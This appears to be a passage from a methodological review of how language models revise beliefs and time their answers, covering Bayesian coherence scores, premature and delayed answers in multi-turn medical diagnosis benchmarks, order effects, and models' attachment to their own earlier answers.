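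After correction, every language model still overreacted on all six datasets where the researchers could measure beliefs, and with all three kinds of prompt. Excess movement was positive and the slope was negative at every step. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. There was no sign of entrenchment. The models tended to propose experiments close to those already in the prompt, even though 92% of their reasoning texts mentioned exploring. Akke and colleagues see overreaction as part of the same dependence on the data the models are given.

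The correction for excess movement is probably conservative, because real overreaction also produces reversals and the method subtracts some of it as noise. But the correction removes only random errors, so any consistent exaggeration remains. The estimated beliefs were clearly overconfident, and Akke and colleagues could not tell whether the models or the judge caused this. If the judge turned every mild preference into a strong one, sensible revisions would look too large. Inferring beliefs from choices avoids using a judge, but the inferred beliefs move whenever a model tries something different, even if its underlying belief has not changed. The same noise correction strengthens the results of He and colleagues, because random error lowers the slope and theirs was positive despite this.

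### Checking revisions against the model's own likelihoods

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared a model's revisions with those its own probabilities implied. Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, and a sentence of evidence. The researchers calculated the expected revision from the ratio between the probability the model gave the sentence after text stating A and the probability it gave the sentence after text stating B. In a separate session, they measured the observed revision, which is how much the sentence changed the model's odds between A and B. If the sentence is eight times as probable after A, the expected revision is 9 decibans. If the odds only go from 1:1 to 2:1, the observed revision is 3 decibans.

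Their score, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, is the correlation between the two:

BCC = Corr(log likelihood ratio, change in log-odds)

The calculation used 6,460 combinations of answers, evidence and earlier conversation, for models of up to about 15 billion parameters that had not been trained as assistants. The table shows the smallest and largest models reported for three of the five families. "Slope" is the observed revision per unit of expected revision.

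| Model | BCC | Slope | Revisions in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.14 billion | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Llama 3, 1.2 billion | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.67 | 0.39 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5, 15 billion | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Larger models were more coherent, with a correlation of 0.91 between the BCC and the logarithm of model size. But the BCC is itself a correlation, so it doesn't measure the size of revisions. A model that made every revision a tenth as large as it should be would still have a BCC of 1. The slope measures size, and it was below 0.5 for every model, where the ideal is 1. Imran and colleagues interpret this as the models updating too little.

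A slope below 1 here means the opposite of a β below 1, because the model's revision is the predicted quantity here but the predictor for β. The likelihoods are also a questionable standard, since the probability of a whole sentence depends on its wording as well as its content, and the slope was lower when the evidence sentences were less probable. The slope also doesn't measure accuracy, since a model with false beliefs about the evidence could apply them coherently.

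### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What changed between two beliefs | Standard | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igoe and colleagues | An experimental result, often inconclusive | Outcomes | Revisions too large |
| Akke and colleagues | A batch of experimental results | Unpredictable direction | Revisions too large |
| He and colleagues | The model's own reasoning | Unpredictable direction | Beliefs moved further the way they leaned |
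| Imran and colleagues | A sentence of evidence | The model's own likelihoods | Revisions too small |

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, since a model could become more entrenched in an opinion when it has no new facts and still overreact when facts arrive. Akke and colleagues note that earlier work found entrenchment only where models had rich knowledge and no new data, and overreaction only where they had no useful knowledge and weak data. Their own tasks combined rich knowledge with a few noisy results, and the models overreacted. They also did so when the prompt hid the chemistry, which suggests that the arrival of data mattered more than prior knowledge.

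The same data can show overreaction or underreaction, depending on which slope is used. Suppose a model's revisions and the justified revisions both have a standard deviation of 4 decibans, but their correlation is only 0.5 because the model often revises at the wrong moments. Predicting the justified revision from the model's gives a slope of 0.5, which counts as overreaction under the definition of β. Predicting the model's revision from the justified one also gives 0.5, which counts as underreaction under the definition used by Imran and colleagues. The model's revisions are the right size overall but poorly matched to the evidence. Where a reference belief exists, a tester should report both slopes and both standard deviations.

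The studies also tested different models. Imran and colleagues tested small models without assistant training, while the two studies that found overreaction used mostly much larger ones. BayesBench's larger models also gave more extreme probabilities than the coin flips justified. EvolveCast reported underreaction in small models, but it used a coarse confidence scale and a crowd that had seen more news. No study here ran the same models through both kinds of test, so the effect of the model can't be separated from the effect of the task.

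The strength of the evidence may matter even more. Akke and colleagues cite card-drawing experiments in which people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, and another in which language models overreacted to weak signals. This fits EDB-Bio, where 88% of the evidence for the drug hypotheses was inconclusive. A tester could check for this pattern with three pairs of bags, mixed 55/45, 70/30 and 90/10, where each chip drawn provides 0.9, 3.7 and 9.5 decibans of evidence, respectively. A model that moved about 4 decibans on every chip would overreact to the first pair, be nearly right on the second, and underreact to the third.

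## Testing for answers given too early

A model can revise its beliefs well and still answer too soon, because answering is a separate decision. To test that decision, the tester presents the same case in four ways:

1. Everything at once. The model gets the original account and the question in one message.
2. Rejoined. The model gets the separate pieces in one message, with the question.
3. Question last. The pieces arrive one per turn, and the question follows the last piece.
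4. Question first. The question comes before any evidence. At every turn the model may wait, answer, or change an earlier answer, and its instructions are to wait until the evidence is sufficient.

As described earlier for split cases, the first three versions separate the effect of splitting the case from the effect of spreading it over several turns. The question-first version gives two scores, one for the model's first answer and one for its final answer. If the final answer is worse than the model's answer when the question comes last, the chance to answer early has done lasting harm.

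However, the last comparison changes both when the model may answer and when it is given the question. Having the question from the start could make it easier to pick out the relevant facts. A fifth version that gives the question first but allows no answers until the end would separate the two effects.

### MINT

In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied this design to the 1,035 multiple-choice cases of the MINT benchmark. 600 cases came from MedQA, a set of exam-style cases, and the rest came from two other exam collections and two sets of dermatology cases. They used the model Qwen 3 32B to cut each case into pieces, label each piece with one of 13 clinical categories, such as physical examination or laboratory results, and rewrite it as a full sentence. The cases average 9.4 turns. Other versions spread the same case over exactly 4, 8, 12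 or 16 turns.

In the rejoining check, the 11 models scored on average only 0.76 points lower on the rejoined pieces than on the original text. Some individual gaps were larger, but mostly on small sets. Med42 8B, for example, dropped from 61.3% to 51.6% on a set of 62 cases, a difference of six cases.

The table gives percentages for seven of the models on MedQA. The accuracy figures for the question-first version exclude cases that the model never answered.

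| Model | Everything at once | First answer | Final answer | Never answered | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 0.8 | 95.0 |
| o4-mini | 95.3 | 76.3 | 93.6 | 1.3 | 94.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 21.7 | 91.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0 | 61.4 | 88.8 | 0.2 | 86.0 |
| Med42 70B | 86.3 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 0.0 | 79.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 78.3 | 73.1 | 76.4 | 50.3 | 75.6 |
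| Qwen 2.5 3B | 53.3 | 36.2 | 29.8 | 27.2 | 50.2 |

The other four were Qwen 3 4B, OLMo 2 7B, Med42 8B and MedGemma 1.5 4B. Every model's first answers were less accurate than the answers it gave when the question came last. GPT-5-mini's final answers were almost as accurate as when the question came last, but those of Med42 70B, a model trained for medicine, were nearly 11 points less accurate.

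Med42 70B is also the clearest case of a model not following instructions. It answered 99.9% of the time after seeing only the question and the options, before any facts about the patient. GPT-5-mini did this in 5.9% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.7%. Fang and colleagues report their largest gain from asking the question last, 62.6 points, for Med42 70B on one of the dermatology sets, so that gain measures the difference between guessing without patient information and answering after reading the case.

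The paper's best-known figure is that over 55% of answers came within the first two turns. This figure appears to come from GPT-5-mini alone, and the models differed widely. In nine-turn cases, the average first answer came at turn 1.0 for Med42 70B, 3.7 for GPT-5-mini, 6.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 7.2 for MedGemma 27B. The amount of information in each turn also depends on how many turns the case is split into. If the question counts as the first turn, the first two turns contain about a third of the case in the four-turn version and a fifteenth in the sixteen-turn version.

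### How many early mistakes the models corrected

Fang and colleagues found that the commercial models changed a wrong first answer to a right one about ten times as often as the reverse. On MedQA, GPT-5-mini went from wrong to right in 20.0% of cases and from right to wrong in 1.7%. That ratio depends partly on how many first answers were wrong, so it is more informative to divide the wrong-to-right changes by the number of wrong first answers and the right-to-wrong changes by the number of right first answers.

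| Model | Wrong first answers later corrected | Right first answers later spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 85% | 2% |
| Med42 70B | 56% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 15% | 44% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrected a smaller share of its early errors than GPT-5-mini did, but it made about half as many, and these may have been on harder cases. Qwen 2.5 3B's answers got worse with more evidence.

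Fang and colleagues argue that holding back an answer lets a model correct itself in this way. But the model made all these corrections after it had already answered, so they are better evidence that an early answer need not stop a capable model from using later facts.

### When an early answer is a fault

A first answer is based on less evidence than a final one, so it should be right less often. In the chip problem, even a perfect reasoner who has to answer after one draw is right only 70% of the time. GPT-5-mini's drop from 95.5% to 76.5% therefore does not by itself show that it misread anything.

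Testers also need to estimate what accuracy was attainable when the model answered. They can stop each case at the piece of evidence where the model first answered, give the evidence so far to doctors or to several strong models, and require an answer. Suppose the model's first answers are right 76% of the time and the best of the others reaches 78% on the same evidence. The model's answers were then about as accurate as the evidence allowed, and its only possible fault is answering too early. If the best of the others reaches 92%, the model also made errors that better use of the same evidence would have avoided.

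Whether the model should have waited depends on what "sufficient" means, and MINT's instructions set no numerical threshold. By the rule for abstaining given earlier, an answer that is right 76.5% of the time is worth giving if the penalty for an error is less than about 3.3 times the reward for a right answer. MINT did not penalize early errors and let the model change its answer at any later turn, so the model could reasonably treat its first answer as a best guess to update later.

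To help tell whether a model is committing too early or only giving a provisional answer, a tester could state the standard, such as "answer only when you are at least 95% sure", and make the first answer final in half of the runs. If the model waits longer when it can't change its answer, its earlier answers in the other runs were provisional. If it answers at the same turn either way, it is committing too early. MINT's prompt also asked for a confidence between 0 and 1 at each turn, so a tester can check the calibration of the first answers.

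GPT-5-mini's answers from the first two turns were apparently no worse than its other first answers, which suggests that it answered early mainly when a case was easy. Fang and colleagues conclude that errors are concentrated in the first two turns, since 18.5% of the answers given then were wrong. But 19.6% of all GPT-5-mini's first answers in nine-turn cases were wrong, regardless of the turn.

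### Early laboratory results

Models may be more likely to answer after seeing some kinds of evidence than others. Fang and colleagues took MedQA cases with laboratory results, fixed the length at ten turns, and moved the results to turn 2, 5 or 10. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer at the turn when the results appeared in 75.0% of cases for turn 2, 13.9% for turn 5 and 8.3% for turn 10. With the results at turn 2, the share was 88.0% for diseases that doctors diagnose mainly from laboratory tests and 45.5% for other diseases.

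The sample seems to have been small, since these percentages are all consistent with 36 cases, 25 of one kind and 11 of the other. The comparison between positions is also biased, because a model can give its first answer at turn 10 only if it has not answered in the first nine turns. The right denominator is the number of cases still unanswered when the results arrive.

A good doctor answers sooner after a decisive test, so early results count as a lure only if they make the answers worse. Across all 249 cases, they barely lowered accuracy. GPT-5-mini's first answers were right 76.8% of the time with early results, 77.6% with results in the middle and 77.1% with late ones. The effect varied by specialty. As the results moved from early to late, accuracy rose from 55% to 91% in dermatology and fell from 65% to 48% in obstetrics and gynaecology, though these figures again come from few cases.

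There is little support here for the paper's advice to save laboratory results for later turns, which it claims prevents a drop of up to 23.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.1% for its first answer when the question came first and 92.4% when the question came last, a gap that matches the paper's figure. The laboratory results came late in both cases, so the gap measures the effect of the question's position.

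### Waiting too long

Half of that gap is due to the opposite fault, never giving an answer. With the question first, the percentages correspond to 172 right first answers, 45 wrong ones and 32 cases that Claude Sonnet 4.6 never answered. With the question last, it gave 230 right answers and 16 wrong ones and left 3 cases unanswered. Putting the question first therefore meant 58 fewer right answers, 29 more wrong ones and 29 more unanswered cases.

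Accuracy figures that leave out unanswered cases hide this. On the full MedQA set, Claude Sonnet 4.6's final answers were right 93.2% of the time, but it answered only 78.3% of the cases, so it solved 73% of all cases. MedGemma 27B solved 38%, although it could solve about 75% when the question came last. Fang and colleagues observe that models that wait longer before answering lose less accuracy at their first answer. This may be partly because those models never answered the hardest cases.

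Some of this waiting may have been reasonable, since the published instructions don't tell the model which piece is last. A model that expects more facts has a reason to hold back, even at turn 9 of 9. Announcing the final piece would show whether the model is too cautious or just waiting for more facts. Either way, a tester should count right answers, wrong answers and unanswered cases separately, each as a share of all cases.

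### Split instructions

An earlier study prompted much of this work. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions across several messages, covering six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. One problem asks how long a boy will take to make enough snowballs for a fight. Separate messages tell the model that he makes 20 an hour, then that he needs 60, and finally that 2 melt every 15 minutes. Someone who answers before the last message will say three hours, but melting reduces his output to 12 an hour, so the right answer is five hours.

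GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. It also sorted each reply into one of seven types, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an attempt at a full answer. The researchers ran over 200,000 conversations with 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces, scoring on average 39% lower than with the full instruction. When the pieces were rejoined, the models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The models' best runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. So the models could often still do the task, but their success varied far more from one run to the next.

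Laban and colleagues attribute part of the drop to early answer attempts. In their account, the models filled gaps in the instruction with assumptions, proposed a complete solution, and then relied on it too heavily when later messages didn't fit. The drop is more striking because a conversation ended as soon as any attempt was right. On tasks marked right or wrong, this gave a model that tried at every turn several chances, compared with one for a model given the full instruction.

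But the researchers deliberately gave the models no sign that more details would follow, so these early attempts were natural responses to requests that seemed complete, not disobedience. The study shows what models did by default, whereas MINT tested whether they could wait when told to.

The best evidence that the earlier turns did lasting harm comes from adding a final message that repeated every piece of information. This raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%, still below the 90.9% it scored when given the same pieces in a fresh prompt. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 50.4% to 66.5%, compared with 84.4% in a fresh prompt. Since the final message contained all the information, the remaining gap of 14 to 18 points must come from the earlier conversation, including the models' own replies.

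GPT-5-mini showed no such damage in MINT. It is newer than GPT-4o, it was explicitly allowed to wait and to change its answer, and it only had to replace one option with another, whereas GPT-4o might have to rewrite a program. Any of these differences could explain the result. In Zhang and colleagues' guessing games, where the text contained no earlier guesses, conversation hardly affected accuracy.

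### Detecting when an agent has settled

In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for signs that a model has settled on an answer before it gives one. They studied agents, which search for documents over several steps before answering. They gave 100 questions that require combining facts to Llama 3.1 70B, ran each question ten times, and recorded the model's internal activity at every step. They then measured how similar this activity was across the ten runs at the same step.

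Questions whose runs were more alike at step 4 also had runs that varied less in length, with a correlation of −0.35. The same pattern appeared in Qwen 2.5 72B (−0.65) and Phi-3 14B (−0.36), and for Llama on a second set of questions (−0.83). Given one stable and one variable question, a monitor for Llama using only three partial runs of each would rank them correctly about 81% of the time.

The measure detects stability, which is different from premature commitment. Runs that had found similar documents also had similar internal activity, and similarity between the documents predicted stable behaviour better than internal similarity did (−0.63). Once Mehta and Datta controlled for the full text of the documents, the link between internal activity and stable behaviour disappeared. The measure also did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Average similarity was 0.90 for questions that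 Llama nearly always got right and 0.93 for questions on which it kept giving the same wrong answer, and the two groups overlapped.

They also told the agent at step 3 to commit to a strategy. Its runs varied 28% less than with a neutral instruction of the same length, but accuracy was about the same (90.8% against 90.2%). Settling early is not an error if the agent has settled on the right reading. To show that it settled too early, the tester has to supply evidence that should change its answer, for example by copying the run at step 4 and adding a document that contradicts the current answer.

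### Models that question a patient

In a real consultation, the doctor also decides what evidence to collect. In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested models on this using a standardised patient. Medical schools usually give this role to an actor, but here Qwen 2.5 32B played it. The model under test started with the patient's details and main complaint. On each turn, it could request the history, a physical examination or one particular test, or give its diagnosis. After ten turns, it had to give a diagnosis.

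Across 468 cases and 15 models, accuracy was on average 12.75 percentage points lower than when the same models saw the whole record. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 65.2% to 49.4%, Qwen 3 32B from 59.4% to 48.3%, and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 47.0% to 23.3%. The quality of the evidence the models cited for their diagnoses fell further, by 24.36 points. In many cases, the diagnosis went from fully correct to wrong rather than to a vaguer one in the right family, so the models did not become more cautious when they had less information.

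Zhan and colleagues blame premature closure, the medical term for premature commitment, and inefficient questioning, but the accuracy figures don't show which is responsible. A model could ask for the wrong tests, run out of turns, or stop with turns to spare, and only the last is premature. It would help to report separate results for runs the model chose to end and runs that reached the turn limit. Even then, the tester would need to show that the unused turns could have produced useful facts.

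Counting a model's questions is not enough to test whether it answers too early. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), which limits the number of questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked clearly fewer than other models, and premature closure may have lowered its score. But some models asked several questions and still took poor histories.

The simulated patient adds another difficulty. When the record didn't mention a symptom, the simulated patient replied that the patient denied it, which turns missing information into evidence against a disease. It also replied that nobody had performed any test missing from the record, revealing which tests the original doctors thought worth ordering.

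### Putting a price on errors and delay

*TCM-DiagCommit* (Hou and Hu, 2026) reveals fixed parts of a patient's record in three stages instead of using a simulated patient. Its 1,834 cases come from traditional Chinese medicine, and the model must choose among syndromes, the field's diagnostic categories. The model sees the main complaint, then the history, then the examination, including the tongue and pulse. At each stage it can commit to a diagnosis, ask for the next stage, defer the decision or abstain. The penalty is 5 points for a wrong diagnosis, 0.25 for an extra stage, 1 for deferring and 1.5 for abstaining.

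The researchers tested DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, MiniMax M3, MiMo V2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus on 915 of the cases. In the main version, each case had 20 possible syndromes, chosen to resemble the right one. The models committed to a diagnosis in 84.0% to 97.3% of cases, and 74.0% to 77.6% of those diagnoses were wrong. Their average penalty was between 3.61 and 4.06 points per case, compared with 1 point for a program that always deferred at the first stage.

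With these penalties, committing to a diagnosis is better than deferring only if the diagnosis is at least 80% likely to be right. The models were right far less often than that, so they clearly committed too often by this standard. However, the prompt's listed contents include a warning about confident errors but not the penalties themselves, so the models could not have worked out the 80% threshold.

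Committing too often is different from committing too early, and waiting longer would probably not have prevented most of these errors. Even with the whole record, the five models were right only 24.7% to 30.3% of the time. Depending on the model, 58 to 81 of the 915 cases, or roughly a tenth of all wrong commitments, ended in a wrong commitment although the model had chosen the right syndrome at the third stage of a parallel test.

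A separate version of the test stopped at the first or second stage, where Hou and Hu counted any commitment to a diagnosis as a mistake. After the main complaint alone, the models committed in only 1.2% to 13.7% of cases, so they usually held back when they had almost no information. After the history, they committed in 45.4% to 81.2% of cases. Between 72% and 77% of those second-stage diagnoses were wrong, about the same as in the main version.

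A program trained on such records gives an idea of the accuracy attainable at each stage. It was right 26.3% of the time after the complaint, 56.1% after the history and 61.3% after the examination. Most of the useful evidence had arrived by the second stage, so it is too strict to call every answer committed to at that stage premature. The models' more serious fault was failing to recognise how little they could infer from any of the records.

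### Microsoft's sequential diagnosis study

Newer systems can diagnose very well when they choose their own evidence. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in Science of MAI-DxO, a program that makes a language model act as a panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

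These results come from a test called SDBench. An earlier account, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describes how the researchers turned 304 of the journal's cases into step-by-step encounters. Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain in *SDBench* that the doctor or AI system starts with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. At each turn, it asks a question, orders a test or commits to a diagnosis. A second model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals only what the doctor or system asks for. A third model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

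This design fixes several weaknesses of the other tests. It has no list of options, so a system can't guess from one as Med42 70B did. Scoring both accuracy and the price of the tests ordered exposes systems that stop too soon as well as those that order everything before answering. When a requested result isn't in the case, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic one, so its replies don't reveal which tests the original doctors ordered. Physicians worked through cases under the same conditions, so their scores give some idea of what was attainable.

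That human standard is low for these cases. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, notes that specialists or teams usually handle such cases, and neither took part. Сизов also reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with the best results from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that the panel method added a further gain. Zhan and colleagues mostly tested much weaker models, so the 12.75-point drop they found may be poor evidence about the systems of late 2026.

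A gatekeeper that knows the diagnosis might invent test results that fit it. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) checked for this using records from a US hospital. Telling simulators the diagnosis made their laboratory results at most 1.4 percentage points more revealing. The audit did not cover scans or pathology reports, where wording could give away more. It found a larger problem in the case descriptions. Even when they did not name the disease, they made diagnosis markedly easier than the information available when the patient arrived. SDBench's hospital cases resemble discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay, so its scores may be too high for the same reason.

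A final accuracy of 83% also does not show how well the system timed its answers. One more test might have corrected some of the 17% of diagnoses that it got wrong, while it might have missed others even with the whole case file. To find out, a tester could give the same system the rest of the case after each wrong diagnosis and ask again. More evidence could have prevented the errors that the system then corrects, and the tester can weigh those errors against the price of the extra tests to judge whether waiting would have been worth it.

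## Testing for over-reliance on early evidence

A model may stay close to its first impression for three reasons. The question itself may have made one answer more likely, which justifies an initial leaning. The model may give extra weight to whatever evidence comes first, which is called a primacy effect. Or it may stick to an answer because it has already given it. All three can produce the same final answer, so to tell them apart, a tester has to vary the order of the evidence and whether the model can see its earlier answer.

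### Two opposed clues

Suppose a water sample is equally likely to have come from a northern or a southern river. One laboratory result is four times as likely if the sample came from the northern river, and another is four times as likely if it came from the southern river. If the result favoring the northern river arrives first, the justified probability that the sample came from that river rises from 0.50 to 0.80, then returns to 0.50 after the second result. If the results arrive in the opposite order, that probability falls from 0.50 to 0.20, then returns to 0.50.

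The table shows the final beliefs of three invented models that answer after each clue. For the last two columns, the tester removes the model's first answer from the conversation before giving the second clue.

| Cause | Northern clue first | Southern clue first | Northern first, earlier answer hidden | Southern first, earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards the northern river | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
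| Extra weight on the first clue | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Loyalty to the earlier answer | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A leaning toward one river persists through every change. It would be correct if, according to the question, 65% of samples came from the northern river, so the tester should compare the model's answer before any evidence with the prior in the question. If the model starts at 0.50 but ends at 0.65 in both orders, it probably treated the northern clue as the stronger one.

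More than one of these causes can affect a real model at once. If a model ends at 0.75 in one order and 0.55 in the other, its log-odds are +4.8 and +0.9 decibans. The average, +2.8, measures the leaning, and half the difference, about 2 decibans, measures the effect of order. The tester should also run each order several times, because runs in the same order can also differ.

A test with only two clues cannot show where in the sequence a model places extra weight, because a model that overrates the first clue and one that neglects the last give the same results. Locating the extra weight requires a longer sequence, with the same clue tried at different positions.

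### One item in several positions

Igoe and colleagues ran such a test on EDB-Bio, their benchmark of biological hypotheses. For 256 hypotheses in each of three areas of biology, they put one strong, highly relevant piece of supporting evidence at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 in a list of ten. The other nine items were neutral filler in a fixed order. A model unaffected by order would give the same probability all four times. The table shows the probability when the strong evidence came first minus the average probability for the three later positions.

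| Model | Effect of first position, in decibans | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 |
| Qwen 3 30B, no reasoning | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 |

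Four of the seven gave the item more weight when it came first (primacy), two gave it less, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no detectable effect. All the effects are small. Even the classifier's is only about a quarter of the weight of one red chip. Qwen 3 30B without reasoning made revisions about eight times too large, which is a much bigger error than its position effect.

Reasoning in text lowered the score by 0.49 decibans in Qwen 3 30B and by 0.45 in Ibis0. The interval for Qwen barely excludes zero, so the evidence comes mainly from Ibis0. In Ibis0, reasoning turned a small preference for the first position into a slightly larger preference for later ones, so it reduced primacy without making the model less sensitive to order.

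Comparing only the first and last positions would have missed the effect in Ibis0 without reasoning, because that model weighted the item about as heavily in tenth place as in first. The averages could also hide large differences between hypotheses, as they did between people in Sarnoff's urn experiment. Neutral filler isolates the effect of position but leaves out conflicting evidence. Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts that people show order effects mainly when the evidence is mixed, so a tester should repeat the test with some opposing items in the list.

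The size of a primacy bias can also depend heavily on the prompt. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 reliably favoured early positions, but the bias measured 0.17 in one version of the test and 0.88 in another, on a logarithmic scale. In the version where the bias was weakest, 10 of the 13 test items showed it. Testing with a single prompt can therefore show the direction of such a bias but not its size.

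A test that changes the order of the evidence has to keep the order of the questions fixed, because question order can also change a model's estimates, as it did in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*. In that study, rewording the scenario in a way that also changed which gender came first had no detectable effect on the models' posteriors.

### Order effects against a statistical reference

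Lei and Cooper compared language models with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a curve and its own uncertainty from the points seen so far. With fixed settings, its final state doesn't depend on the order of the points. For each of 60 unknown curves from six mathematical families, they revealed the same 20 points in three orders: most informative first, least informative first, and random.

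The language models' predictions did not always do so. Each prediction came from a separate prompt that listed the points but not the model's earlier predictions, so the difference can't be explained by the model sticking to an earlier answer. When the least informative points came first, the models stayed confident for longer and revised little. That is a poor response to weak evidence, but it does not show that the models gave the first points extra weight.

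Two further conditions added a false point at step 11 or step 19, placed where the Gaussian process was most confident and far from its prediction. Accuracy dropped abruptly, and it recovered less when the false point came at step 19, with only one true point to follow. This suggests that late evidence can also have a strong influence. But the false points could have differed in more than their order, because the location and size of each depended on the points before it. Inserting an identical false point at both steps would remove that difference.

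The Gaussian process is also a better standard for judging how the order of evidence should affect a model's answers than for judging what the model should believe. It did not incorporate the fact that every curve came from one of six families, and a reasoner who knew this could justifiably be more certain.

Other studies also report more weight on recent evidence. In the changing-coin experiment of Gupta and colleagues, the best-fitting discount gave older flips less weight for every model, though some discounting was reasonable because the coin changed. Igoe and colleagues cite other work in which models discounted earlier evidence compared with an ideal calculation. Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who judged a sequence of outcomes often gave the latest one too much weight. However, shuffling the first four rounds of the flight-booking task made no significant difference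 to the trained Gemma models that Tsvilodub and colleagues studied.

### Showing or hiding the first answer

Testers can delete a model's first answer from the conversation, whereas a person would still remember it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) used this to isolate a model's tendency to stick with an answer because it can see that it gave it. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. A second prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx", then asked for a final answer. Some prompts added advice from a fictional second model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. Because the adviser was fictional, the researchers could choose whether it agreed with the first answer.

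Gemma changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. Some of that difference may be harmless, because the researchers sampled replies with some randomness and a visible answer would prevent some chance changes. The confidence results are better evidence of a fault. With no advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was on average 0.21 too high when the answer was visible and almost exactly right when it was hidden, even though seeing the answer gave it no new information about the city.

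The researchers checked three other explanations:

- Copying. On an easy task, choosing the even number from two, they replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. The model changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it was not simply repeating what it saw.
- Reliance on the prompt over memory. They invented cities and listed all the latitudes in the prompt. The model still changed visible answers less often than hidden ones, 17.2% against 33.2%.
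- Attachment to any earlier answer. They told the model that the first answer came from a different language model of similar size. The change rates were then 33.2% for visible answers and 31.3% for hidden ones, so the effect had disappeared.

The last result suggests that the model favors its own answer. But the prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which was a reason to give its answer little weight. A stricter comparison would state the same accuracy for both sources.

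Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed visible answers less often than hidden ones. o1-preview changed 18.1% of visible answers and 42.6% of hidden ones. For GPT-4o, the gap nearly disappeared when the adviser disagreed, and the model changed 83.8% of visible answers and 87.9% of hidden ones.

This is probably because GPT-4o, like the two Gemma models, also overreacted to opposing advice, which was the latest evidence it had. Suppose a model has 0.80 confidence in its answer, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The odds fall from 4 to 4 × 3/7, or 1.7, so confidence should fall to 0.63. When Gemma 3 12B's initial answer was hidden from it, its revisions after opposing advice averaged 2.58 times the Bayesian size. A revision that large would lower confidence in this example to about 0.37, and the model would switch answers. After supporting advice, its revisions averaged only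 1.10 times the Bayesian size. Even when the prompt put the adviser's accuracy at 50%, no better than chance, the model switched more than half the time if its initial confidence was below 0.77.

The Gemma models and GPT-4o therefore gave too much weight both to their own answers and to disagreement. These two biases can partly cancel out in a test that always shows a model its first answer and then contradicts it.

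### Earlier judgments in intensive care

The largest study of how a model's earlier judgments affect its later ones uses hospital records. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) selected 1,000 intensive-care patients who later went onto a ventilator through a breathing tube, and 1,000 similar patients who did not. A model estimated the probability that a patient would go onto a ventilator in the next 24 hours. It did this at 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours after admission, unless ventilation had already begun. In one version, the model received only the patient's data. In the other, it also received its previous assessment, including its estimate and reasons, and had to keep or revise it.

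The main model was Qwen 3 8B, without visible reasoning. Across 4,580 assessments after the first, seeing its earlier judgment increased the model's error in 46.2% of cases, reduced it in 30.3% and made no difference in the rest. The average error rose by 3.6 percentage points. The results were almost the same for a second set of 2,000 patients, where the model estimated who would need drugs to support their blood pressure. Its error increased in 46.7% of those cases and fell in 28.8%.

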